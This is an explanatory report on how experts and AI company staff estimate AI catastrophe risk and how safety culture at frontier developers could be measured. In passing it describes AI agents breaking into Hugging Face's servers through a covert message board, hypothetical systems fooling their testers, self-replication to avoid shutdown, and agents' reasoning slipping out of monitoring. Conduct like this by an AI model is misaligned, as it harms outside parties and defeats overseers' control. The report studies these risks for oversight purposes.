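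If those 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. The risks overlap, so the experts may not have believed the combined chance was close to that, but an interviewer could have asked them for it. When the experts assumed that pragmatic precautions were in place, the number of risks above 10% fell from 18 to five. A respondent who isn't told what to assume about precautions will choose an assumption without saying so.

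FRI asked about much worse events in a 2022 tournament, which ran from June to October and involved 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, according to a summary co-written by Hadshar. Karger reports that the experts gave human extinction from any cause a 6% chance by 2100, and the superforecasters 1%. For an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 20% and 9%. The experts' probability was six times the superforecasters' for extinction, but only about twice theirs for the lesser catastrophe. If FRI had asked only one of these questions, the results would have given a misleading idea of how much the groups disagreed.

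Many surveys ask about extinction and permanent disempowerment together. This makes sense if both would be equally final, but the combined probability doesn't show which outcome the respondent fears. One reader of FRI's work thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes from AI in general. "Disempowerment" is also vague. If people gradually let AI advisers make most decisions, and the advisers serve them well, some respondents would call that disempowerment and others progress.

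An interviewer can split the question in two and give both halves the same date:

> What is the probability that, at some time before the end of 2050, fewer than 5,000 people are alive and AI is a main cause?
>
> What is the probability that, at the end of 2050, more than 5,000 people are alive, but AI systems control armies, money and food supplies, and no human institution can overrule them?

Respondents could still disagree about what "control" means in the second question, but the question excludes the helpful advisers, as long as people can dismiss them.

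### AI Impacts' three wordings

AI Impacts, whose surveys produced the dates for full automation, also asks published AI researchers about the worst outcomes. Its general question is how likely "future AI advances" are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Respondents each got one of three versions, chosen at random. These were the results in 2023:

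| Version | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| General question | 5% | 16.2% |
| General question, but "within the next 100 years" | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems as the cause | 10% | 19.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way for AI advances to end in disaster, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together, yet respondents' median estimate for it was twice as high. The third version describes a mechanism, which probably makes the outcome easier to imagine. The general version leaves respondents to come up with mechanisms themselves, and they may not think of many. The deadline made less difference, perhaps because people who expect a disaster mostly expect it this century. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), who ran the survey, report that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance, depending on the question.

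An interviewer who spends ten minutes discussing how AI could escape human control before asking for the probability of catastrophe will probably get a higher number than one who asks straight away. Discussing only the safeguards first would probably lower the number. It is best to ask for one number before the discussion and another after it, and to report both.

For the general question in the December 2024 round, Portfolio reports a mean of 18.3% and a median of 10%. The Czech technology site SMARTmania reports 1,489 respondents, but Portfolio's fuller account shows that this was the total for all three versions of the question. If AI Impacts divided respondents as it did in 2023, when about half got the general question, the 10% median comes from roughly 750 people. Across the three versions, the mean was 18.2%, with 51% of respondents giving at least 10% and 26% giving at least 25%.

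The median for the general question doubled in a year, but the mean rose by only two percentage points. People often answer 5% or 10% and rarely 7%, so a few changed answers can double the median. For example, if 49% of respondents say 10% or more and most of the others say 5%, the median can be 5%, but it becomes 10% if two more people in every hundred switch to 10%. The share of respondents above a fixed level would show the change more accurately.

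Who answers can matter even more than the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard event an adapted version of the general question before the event started. The mean was 50.5%, and the median answer was in the 40–60% bin. The audience had chosen to attend a discussion of AI risk, which probably explains much of the difference. But the organisers had also added a remark about "unimpeded" AI development and offered ranges instead of asking for a number, so we can't tell how much each change contributed.

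*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked AI models the general question word for word and got about 10%. This adds little evidence beyond the researchers' median, because the models were probably trained on text that discusses such surveys. An employee who has never thought hard about the question may also repeat a number they have heard. The interviewer can check by asking where the number comes from and what would halve it.

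### One in how many?

People answering in percentages tend to use whole numbers, and the smallest one above zero is 1%, or 1 in 100. Asking for odds ("one in how many?") makes it easier to give a smaller figure, and reference events give respondents something to compare it with. FRI has tested this on members of the public, who gave far lower chances of extinction when asked for odds and shown reference events than when asked for percentages.

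Coin flips are a convenient comparison in an interview. The chance of ten heads in a row is about 1 in 1,000, and the chance of 20 is about 1 in a million. If a respondent puts the chance of extinction at 1%, the interviewer can ask whether it really seems ten times as likely as ten heads in a row.

The lower answers aren't necessarily better, though. A list that contains only freak events suggests that extinction belongs among them, much as magnified scales lowered patients' estimates of their chances of a heart attack. A fairer list would also include common events, such as getting heads on one coin toss (1 in 2) or on three in a row (1 in 8). If the respondent's percentage and odds still disagree by a factor of a thousand, the respondent doesn't have a stable estimate, and the interviewer should record that instead of choosing the more plausible number.

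### Conditional trees

A probability alone doesn't show which events to watch for. For *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), an FRI team interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. The interviewers first asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, defining extinction as fewer than 5,000 people being alive at any time before then. They then asked for events that would greatly change that estimate and had at least a 10% chance of happening. An event could depend on an earlier one, so the answers formed branches, such as "if AI systems start doing X by 2030, then watch for Y by 2050".

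The team turned these events into 75 questions that someone could later settle. One was whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country would do any of several things, such as stopping 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election or freezing assets that affect 1% of the population for over a year. Eight superforecasters then estimated the probability of each event, and of extinction if the event did or didn't happen. The team used these estimates to rank the questions by value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects to learn from the answer.

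A question can score badly because the surprising answer is too unlikely. In another FRI project, a group of sceptics gave a 1% chance that METR or a similar body would conclude by 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. If that happened, their estimate of the risk from AI would rise from 0.1% to 1%. If it didn't, which they thought 99% likely, the estimate would fall only to about 0.09%.

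For a worried forecaster who gives AI a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe, a useful question might be whether some good news will arrive by 2030. If the forecaster gives the news a 20% chance, and would lower their estimate to 6.2% with it and raise it to 29.7% without it, their estimate will change noticeably either way. These numbers are consistent, because 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% is 25%.

McCaslin and colleagues compared some of their questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. For questions due by 2030, theirs were nine times as informative on average. The highest-scoring question overall, about AI causing large-scale deaths and governments failing to respond effectively, reached 6.3% of the maximum possible score, compared with 0.3% for the best platform question. The comparison favors the interviews a little, since people on these platforms usually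 pick questions that interest them, not questions whose answers would help them predict extinction. The scores measure how much eight people think they would change their minds, which may differ from how much they actually will.

The method takes a lot of work, so McCaslin and colleagues suggest writing only one or two questions per interview in future, which is realistic for an hour with a company researcher. Staff at frontier developers would be particularly good at suggesting events that happen inside a company first. One of the 75 questions was whether developers would have to spend more than $5 million trying to disable an AI system that had been seeking power. Insiders would probably know about that long before the public did.

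### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

FRI's other project brought together people who disagreed, to find out why. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI read, made forecasts and argued with each other. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned group were experts recommended by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Half of the sceptics put in at least 80 hours, and half of the concerned group at least 31.

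The two groups hardly converged. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of that fall came from the debate. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of the six said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

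Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so the disagreement wasn't a simple misunderstanding. Different expectations about the years up to 2030 also explained little of it. Answering the best short-term question they found would be expected to close only about one percentage point of a gap of more than 20. Both groups also thought AI would probably outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 (the sceptics said 90% and the concerned group 88%).

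The groups started from different comparisons. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly, so rapid extinction was unlikely. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, had often wiped out less intelligent ones. Both comparisons are reasonable, and no forecast about the next few years can show which one fits AI.

The two groups also differed about timing. When asked about a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being, the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the concerned group gave 40%. Their views looked far more opposed when the deadline was 2100. An interviewer should therefore ask a sceptical respondent about more than one deadline, because "not this century" and "never" call for different precautions.

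A company could run a smaller version of this by pairing a worried employee with a sceptical colleague for an afternoon. They probably won't agree by the end, but the company might learn which events each is watching for and whether they would support the same safeguards anyway. One of the FRI sceptics said their side considered even a 1% risk high.

### Breaking the risk into steps

Many people find it easier to judge the steps that lead to a disaster than the disaster itself. In 2025, the nonprofit SaferAI broke AI-assisted cyberattacks into steps and estimated how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. An organiser can also ask the people who know most about each step. AI company staff may have useful views on whether a model could get past a safety test, but epidemiologists know more about whether health services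 could contain an outbreak.

Suppose the event is that, by the end of 2035, an AI system acting against its developers' instructions causes at least a million deaths. A company researcher might give these answers:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Will any AI system by then be capable of causing a million deaths if it tried? | 60% |
| If so, will such a system try? | 20% |
| If one tries, will it succeed? | 25% |

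The chance of all three is 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.25, or 3%. But when the interviewer asked for a direct estimate at the start, the researcher said 10%.

When asked about the difference, the researcher realises that the last answer assumed today's defences and AI systems. If the first two steps have happened, a very capable system has already fooled the people who trained and tested it, so it would probably be hard to stop. The researcher raises the last answer to 50%, and the second to 30% because more capable systems may be harder to train reliably. The chain now gives 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 9%, three times the first result.

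The remaining percentage point may come from routes that the chain leaves out. For example, a disobedient system might cause the deaths as a side effect of something else, without trying to. The full calculation is:

P(event) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | steps 1 and 2) + P(other routes)

The direct estimate must be at least as high as the probability of the chain, because the chain is one way for the event to happen and other routes may add to the total. If it is lower, the interviewer should show the respondent both figures and ask which of their answers they trust least.

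Multiplication can also turn modest caution into a large error. If a person believes that each of three steps is 90% likely but says 80% to be safe, the result is 51% instead of 73%. With ten steps, it's 11% instead of 35%. A sceptic who wants a small number can get one by adding more steps that each sound reasonable. When the steps are unlikely, caution can make the result too high. Three steps with a 5% chance each give about 1 in 8,000, but someone who is drawn towards 50% and says 15% for each gets about 1 in 300.

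Averaging across people before multiplying causes another error. If one expert gives each of the three steps 80% and another gives each 20%, their overall probabilities are 51% and 0.8%, which average 26%. Averaging the answers to each step first gives 50% for each step, and an overall probability of only 12.5%. The organiser should therefore multiply each person's answers before averaging whenever the same people have answered every step.

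### What staff said in September 2026

Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. TheWrap (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and gave his own probability. Two more figures come from Palisade Research's frominside.ai videos, which SMARTmania summarises.

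| Who | What happens | By when | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | AI kills all humans | Within the next decade | More than 10% |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | Human extinction | No date reported | At least 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Human extinction | No date reported | About 50% |
| Median AI Impacts respondent, 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | No deadline | 10% |

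Hubinger's figure is considerably more pessimistic than the AI Impacts median, though the two look similar. His covers only deaths, while the survey question also covers disempowerment, and it covers only ten years. If the risk stayed the same every year, a 10% chance over one decade would grow to about 55% over 75 years. Hubinger may well think that most of the danger falls in the next decade, in which case his figure for the century would be much lower than 55%. He said the risk from present models was low and that he worried about superintelligence that arises when AI improves itself. His ten-year estimate is also at least half of what FRI's concerned group, whose members FRI chose because they were worried, gave for the rest of the century.

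"More than 10%" is also only a lower limit. It would be true of someone who believed the probability was 11% or 60%. Coxon's own statement, that people building AI earnestly believe it "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade, contains no probability, so someone who put the chance at one in a thousand could agree with it.

These figures don't show what a whole workforce thinks, because nobody knows how many colleagues would have answered differently. If only one in 50 of a company's 3,000 employees put the chance of extinction above 10%, those 60 people would still be more than enough to supply every quotation in the press. Hubinger works on this problem, and people who think the danger is negligible rarely choose that job or post about the subject. Palisade recruited people for its videos through its own contacts and interviewed a disproportionate number of safety staff. It had published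 12 of its 22 interviews when SMARTmania wrote about them.

CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* mentions a July open letter in which more than 1,300 AI company staff asked the US government to support work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. The letter is good evidence that worry extends well beyond a few safety researchers. But it doesn't show how likely the signatories think catastrophe is, because they weren't asked for a probability and could have signed out of fear of extinction, unemployment or a careless competitor.

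It isn't obvious which way public statements are biased. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* reports that the computer scientist Wendy Hall suspected some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" before the companies sold shares to the public. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers of the videos to be suspicious of her because the company pays her. Coxon, by contrast, said that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press, but that "I hear the same people express fear privately".

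Coxon's claim is plausible, and Samuel Marks, who leads research on overseeing advanced AI at Anthropic, has similarly written that more senior employees are generally more concerned. But both were reporting what colleagues had told them, and people tend to confide in those who already share their fears. Someone who resigns over safety probably hears more such fears than the average engineer does.

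An outside researcher could test the claim by asking a random sample of staff the same dated question in confidence and recording their seniority in broad groups. The researcher could also ask them, "What figure would you give if a journalist asked you this and printed your name?" If Coxon is right, the private figures will be higher than the public ones, with the largest difference among senior staff. If the marketing explanation is right, the private figures will be lower.

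## Asking staff about their employer's safety culture

An engineer who describes how the company reacted to a failed safety test is recalling an event rather than predicting one, and usually knows what happened. The main danger is that the engineer may leave out the awkward part, and that the colleagues with the most to tell may refuse to talk.

### Culture and climate

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) brought the term "safety culture" into common use after the 1986 Chernobyl accident. In 1991 its advisers defined the term, roughly, as the characteristics and attitudes of an organisation and its people that give safety issues the attention they deserve, ahead of everything else. At an AI company, safety culture includes how staff respond to an ambiguous test result on the evening before a launch.

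Safety climate is narrower than safety culture. It is what staff think at a given moment about how seriously their employer takes safety, and a ten-minute questionnaire can measure it. Culture is harder to measure because insiders stop noticing their own habits. If managers always set the launch date before safety tests begin, staff may not think to mention it. Climate can also change within days of an incident, while habits take years to change.

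Safety culture matters at AI companies because, as *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) points out, senior managers make the big decisions about risk, but people several levels below them create and observe the risk. Staff may also discover new dangers by accident. If an engineer fixing an unrelated bug sees a model do something odd, they have to believe it's worth reporting.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, warns against treating safety culture as a tool that a company can deploy. It describes culture as what makes an action legitimate, such as a junior pilot overriding a senior one. A good survey score is therefore not a safeguard in the way a monitoring system is. If a company pays managers for higher scores, it will probably get them even if nothing else changes.

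### How nuclear plants and airlines assess it

The IAEA's 2016 guide, *Performing Safety Culture Self-assessments*, recommends document review, questionnaires, observation, focus groups and interviews. The assessors analyse each method's results separately, then compare them. They describe the culture before judging it against a standard, so that they don't look only for departures from that standard.

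Disagreements between methods are often the most useful result. Suppose 85% of an AI company's staff tick "I could stop a dangerous test" on a questionnaire, which looks like good news on its own, but the logs contain no stopped tests in two years. Interviewers might learn that no test has looked dangerous, or that staff believe they have the authority to stop one but wouldn't risk using it.

An assessor can borrow questionnaire items from the Nordic Safety Climate Questionnaire (NOSACQ-50), which Kines and colleagues published in 2011 after testing it on workers in the Nordic countries. Respondents agree or disagree with its 50 statements on a four-point scale with no neutral option. The statements cover seven subjects, including management's priorities, whether management treats people fairly after an accident, and whether workers trust the safety systems. Many of the statements would need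 rewriting for an AI company because they are about injuries to the workers themselves.

In an airline's Line Operations Safety Audit, trained observers sit in the cockpit on ordinary flights and record errors and how the crew handles them. The airline agrees not to punish pilots for what the observers see. An AI company could let an outsider sit in on launch meetings on the same terms, though people behave better when watched, at least for the first few meetings.

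Aviation also separates collecting safety reports from punishing people. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for the US aviation regulator. NASA removes names before passing anything on, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, unless it involved an accident or a crime. Frontier developers have no equivalent shared body, so an employee who reports a near miss usually has to trust the company where it happened.

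### Do climate scores predict accidents?

Higher staff ratings of safety climate are associated with fewer accidents, but the relationship is weak. *Workplace Safety*, a 2009 meta-analysis by Christian, Bradley and colleagues, found a correlation of −0.39 between a work group's average climate score and its accidents and injuries. For individuals' own scores, the correlation was only −0.14. This difference is a reason to report results by team, as long as the teams are large enough to protect people's identities.

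The direction of cause is also uncertain, because an accident makes people think worse of their employer. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) found that organisations' climate scores correlated with later injuries at −0.24, but that earlier injuries correlated slightly more strongly with later climate scores, at −0.29. A frontier developer that surveys its staff just after an incident should therefore expect a low score, which is a poor predictor of the next incident.

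A correlation of −0.24 is small in practical terms. If both measures follow bell curves, an organisation with a better-than-median safety climate has about a 58% chance of having a better-than-median injury record. With a correlation of −0.39, the chance is 63%. Both meta-analyses corrected their figures for measurement error, so scores from a real questionnaire would predict injuries somewhat less well.

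Nuclear power is a closer comparison to AI development than building sites are, because its worst accidents are rare and don't mainly hurt individual workers. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) compared survey answers from 2,876 staff at 63 US nuclear sites with the plants' safety records. Plants with better survey scores tended to have better records in the same period, but the evidence on later performance was weaker and depended on the measure. None of the plants had a meltdown, so the study couldn't show whether survey scores predict one.

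Companies have confused preventing everyday accidents with preventing disasters before. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. An independent panel later found that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence that its processes were safe. An AI company could make the same mistake by treating fewer rude chatbot answers as evidence that it would handle an escaped model well.

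Nobody has tested whether climate scores predict anything at frontier developers, and there are too few companies for a correlation across them to mean much. A company with thousands of staff could instead test whether its teams' scores predict outcomes such as how quickly each team reports an odd result. Until someone does this, a low score is best used to decide where to interview.

### Eight questions about events

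"How free do you feel to raise safety concerns, from 1 to 5?" is easy to answer and almost impossible to check. One person's 4 may be another's 2. If the interviewer asks for a specific event, the respondent has to remember something, and a colleague or a document can confirm it. These eight questions fit into an hour:

| Question | Reassuring answer | Worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the last time a launch, test or training run was delayed for a safety reason. Who made the call? | A recent case, which someone below the executives started | Nobody can think of one, or the delay cost the company nothing |
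| When did someone last stop work over a false alarm? What happened to them? | Nothing, or their manager thanked them | Blame, jokes, or "nobody would dare" |
| Take the last bad result from a safety test. Who heard about it, and in what words? | The decision-makers saw the original result within days | The wording got milder at each level |
| Which safety check did your team last shorten, skip or postpone? Who agreed to it? | A named person accepted the risk in writing | The deadline arrived and nobody decided |
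| What happened to the last safety concern that you or a colleague raised? | A reply with reasons, even if the answer was no | No reply, or the colleague stopped getting invited to meetings |
| If your manager were hiding a serious risk, whom would you tell? | A person or channel outside the manager's control | "Nobody", or "a journalist" |
| Without looking it up, what result would oblige your company to delay a model, and who decides? | Roughly correct, and the same in every team | Guesses, or a different decision-maker each time |
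| When did you last keep a safety concern to yourself? Why? | Somebody else had already reported it | Fear, or a belief that nobody would act |

A single worrying answer doesn't prove much. If a respondent can't remember any delays for safety reasons, the company may ignore dangers or deal with them early, or the respondent may have joined recently. The interviewer can ask about the closest call the respondent remembers, then ask someone on another team the same question.

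The false-alarm question is probably the most informative of the eight. Companies tend to praise anyone who prevents a disaster, so staff learn whether they really have the authority to stop work by watching what happens to someone who used it and turned out to be wrong.

The first two questions would suit a case at OpenAI from July 2026, when the company's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI on 27 June. Responders traced the alert to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue.

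Letting an evaluation continue after an alert may look like a bad decision in hindsight but may have been reasonable given what the on-call staff knew. An interviewer would ask them what they thought was happening, whether they could have stopped the evaluation without anyone's permission, and what the consequences of stopping it would have been. An answer like "We misread the alert" suggests a need for better tools or training, while "We didn't want to be the ones who ruined a week's work" is a problem of culture.

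In October OpenAI cancelled the launch of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, citing safety concerns, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. Taken at face value, this is the kind of event the first question is meant to uncover. The interviewer would still want to know who first objected, how long the decision took, and whether the model had also disappointed commercially.

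Asking staff who decides matters more when a company reorganises. OpenAI had one team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models, but moved the work on biological and cyber risks into the teams that build the systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* acknowledges that this puts the analysis closer to the engineering, as many security organisations have done, but questions whether anyone still has the standing to say that a model has reached a critical threshold. That concern is justified if ten employees name six different people as the decision-maker.

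### What anyone has measured at frontier developers

No frontier developer has published a staff survey of its own safety culture or climate, and the difficulty of running surveys doesn't explain why. Anthropic polled its staff about AI's future abilities in August 2026, and it could also have asked whether they felt able to object to a launch.

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Its standard for best practice includes at least one anonymised survey in which 70% or more of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. The standard also includes a two-year period without a credible case of retaliation. The index's evidence on the reporting culture of nine AI companies includes no staff survey from any of them.

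What the index has instead is mostly paperwork and press reports. The institute sent companies a questionnaire with 34 questions, 16 of them about whistleblowing, and five companies responded. It then scored each company's whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 on 29 points:

| Company | Average score for whistleblowing policy |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 5.4 |
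| Meta | 4.7 |
| xAI | 1.0 |

These scores reflect what a company has promised, not how people use it, because a legal department can truthfully describe a hotline that nobody trusts. Meta's policy scored reasonably well, but the index's reviewers thought the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former director. The index also counted missing information as zero, which penalises secrecy and bad policy equally.

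Every company scored zero for measuring whether its reporting system works, for example by tracking outcomes, retaliation and the satisfaction of people who reported concerns. Every company also scored zero for checking for retaliation during the year after an investigation. Companies may do some of this privately, and if so, the results would be among the easiest evidence to publish, because totals needn't identify anyone.

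Press reports can miss problems. The index found no public record of whistleblowing or retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, all of which scored 0.5 or less for their policies. A company with no known cases may treat its staff well or may frighten them into silence, and the only way to tell which is to ask them.

When rating safety culture, outside reviewers have also given credit for surveys on other subjects. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave xAI 50% for risk culture, partly because its framework was the only one to mention surveying employees. But the survey xAI described was about future developments in AI, such as gains on benchmarks, so an employee could answer every question without mentioning how the company treats bad news.

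The most direct attempt to ask staff about safety culture is an anonymous survey run by AIWI, an outside nonprofit that works on protections for AI employees. The survey is for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers whether they know of concerns someone could raise, what stops them from speaking up, how their companies evaluate concerns and which channels exist for raising them. The core survey takes five minutes and an optional extension takes ten. AIWI plans a report, but no results were public by early December 2026.

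Several features of the survey are worth copying. An outside university's ethics board approved it, AIWI tells respondents to use their own device and network, and they don't have to name their employer. Leaving out the employer protects respondents, but the results may not show which company has a problem. AIWI doesn't intend to compare companies anyway, partly so that nobody has a reason to make their employer look better or worse.

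Verifying that respondents work in the industry is harder. AIWI includes trivial questions that only an insider could answer, and looks for odd patterns in how people complete the form. It promises "no metadata collection" in one place on its page but says in another that it monitors metadata on survey completion. The second statement may refer to something harmless, such as skipped pages, but a nervous employee who notices the contradiction probably won't complete the survey.

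Existing interviews offer only fragmentary evidence about safety culture. The company researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed said that management encouraged talk of self-improving AI. That is a good sign, but it is much easier for a manager to discuss a future catastrophe than to listen when someone wants to delay next week's launch.

METR interviewed key Anthropic employees for its review of the company's 2025 report on sabotage by AI models, and combined their answers with internal documents and written replies. The review covered the risk from the models rather than the company's safety culture, but its mix of sources is close to what the IAEA recommends.

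Documented complaints and reports of staff concerns show that problems exist, but not what share of employees have those concerns. AIWI has summarised 16 anonymous cases of safety concerns at Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI from March 2025 to February 2026. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) describes a report for the US government that found significant worries among AI company workers.

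### What the White House accord's auditors will check

Six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which signed through Elon Musk) agreed to outside audits on 29 September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the White House accord has four layers:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
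- an internal team that checks those controls and makes sure that someone fixes the problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from the teams and the auditors

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that in December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026. They also agreed to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold a board committee meeting by the same date. The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

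None of the accord's four layers requires a staff survey. An auditor could confirm that an alarm works without learning that staff are afraid to act on it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't name a common auditor or a single method. Even if some auditors interview staff, readers may therefore not be able to compare the companies.

The accord still gives an interviewer an opportunity to question staff, because checking whether a control works can reasonably include talking to the people who operate it. An auditor could pick five recent alerts from the logs, interview whoever was on call, and ask what they would have needed in order to stop the work. The auditor could send the results straight to the board committee, so that the managers staff described couldn't edit them first.

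### Wanting to look good and being afraid

Social desirability bias is respondents' tendency to give answers that make them look good. Many people join an AI company because they care about safety, so they want "I would stop the launch" to be true. Anonymity helps only partly, because people also want to look good to themselves. Questions about past events help more, because people can easily believe that they would speak up but find it harder to invent an occasion when they did.

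Some staff know the true answer but withhold it because they fear retaliation. They may lose their job, their shares or an interesting project. Subtler retaliation is harder to prove, and the person may not be sure that it happened. Even asking how the reporting system works can feel risky, since colleagues may wonder why they want to know.

Fear distorts a survey most by keeping frightened staff from responding. Suppose that 60 of a company's 100 safety staff feel able to raise concerns and 40 don't. If three quarters of the first group respond but only a quarter of the second, the survey gets 45 positive answers and 10 negative ones. The company can then announce that 82% of respondents feel able to raise concerns, which is above the Future of Life Institute's 70%, even though only 60% of its safety staff do. A company should therefore publish the response rate next to the score, and treat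 a falling response rate as a warning.

Frightened staff are more likely to respond to an outside interviewer, provided that their employer never sees individual answers. Reporting results only for groups above a minimum size also helps keep individual answers private. For groups below that size, a company should combine small teams, or two years of answers from one team, because leaving them out would exclude small safety teams, whose answers matter most.

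After OpenAI's board tried to remove Sam Altman in 2023, the company commissioned an inquiry, which found no reason to remove him. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* cites a Washington Post report that employees had no way to share information with the investigators in confidence. The inquiry's conclusion may have been right, but nobody can know what staff would have said if they could have spoken confidentially.

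### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety or alignment. OpenAI and the three disagree about the reason.

OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, but it didn't publish the details.

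Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR when METR investigated the Hugging Face breach. He wrote that OpenAI told him, verbally and without examples, that it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed OpenAI had really fired him for spending months warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its AI agents' reasoning.

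The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026) also reports Balesni's and Wang's accounts. Balesni denied leaking the company's intellectual property and said OpenAI had told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. Wang thought the remaining staff would conclude that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders "could be next".

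Outsiders can't settle who is right from these statements. OpenAI may have good legal reasons for not describing a former employee's misconduct, but silence would also be convenient if the firings were unjustified. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers. He also quotes a staff memo in which an OpenAI research leader "strongly agreed" with the recommendations in the researchers' open letter, including an open culture of dialogue with outside safety groups. He points out that OpenAI would have expressed support whether or not it meant it.

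The case matters to interviewers whichever account is true, because anyone at OpenAI who gets an interview request after October has reason to consider both. If the researchers are right, an employee can lose their job for being candid with an evaluator whom the company itself invited. If OpenAI is right, a safety researcher can be fired for seriously breaking the rules on information while apparently believing they were following them.

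A written policy doesn't remove the risk. In January, OpenAI (2026) published a new version of its policy on raising concerns, which protects employees' rights to raise issues about AI safety, the law and company rules. AIWI called it the most comprehensive whistleblowing policy at any frontier company, at 13 pages, up from three. AIWI still recommends that employees get professional legal advice rather than rely on a company's commitments alone. Employees can't easily tell whether a research interview counts as a protected disclosure.

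An interviewer shouldn't say "You won't get into trouble", because only the employer can promise that, and the employer might later decide that the respondent broke some other rule. The interviewer can promise only how they will handle the answers, and should refuse internal documents unless both sides have agreed to it in writing.

If the company has approved the interviews, it should write to respondents, listing the agreed topics, naming who settles disputes, and promising not to discipline anyone for an honest answer on those topics. The three researchers similarly urged OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

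The dismissals may also have made staff less candid in later surveys. An employee who would have admitted in September to staying quiet may not admit it in November, even if their own manager behaves exactly as before. Anyone who compares results from before and after the dismissals should point this out.

### A die that hides the answer

Randomised response lets people answer a sensitive question without revealing their own answer to anyone, including the interviewer. Suppose a company's outside auditor asks 200 staff:

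> In the past year, have you kept a safety concern to yourself because you feared the consequences?

Each person privately rolls a die. Those who roll a 1 say "yes" whatever the truth is, those who roll a 6 say "no", and everyone else answers honestly. If someone says "yes", a manager can't tell whether they answered honestly or rolled a 1.

The auditor can still estimate the total. If π is the share of staff who really kept quiet, one sixth of all respondents say "yes" because of the die, and four sixths give a true answer:

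share saying yes = 1/6 + (4/6) × π

If 60 of the 200 (30%) say "yes", then π = (0.300 − 0.167) / 0.667, or 20%. This means about 40 people have kept a safety concern to themselves out of fear, and the auditor doesn't know who they are.

Randomisation protects respondents but makes the estimate less precise. The 95% range is about 10% to 30%, whereas 200 honest answers to a direct question would give 14% to 26%. With 20 people, the margin is about 30 percentage points either way, so the method is useless for a single small team.

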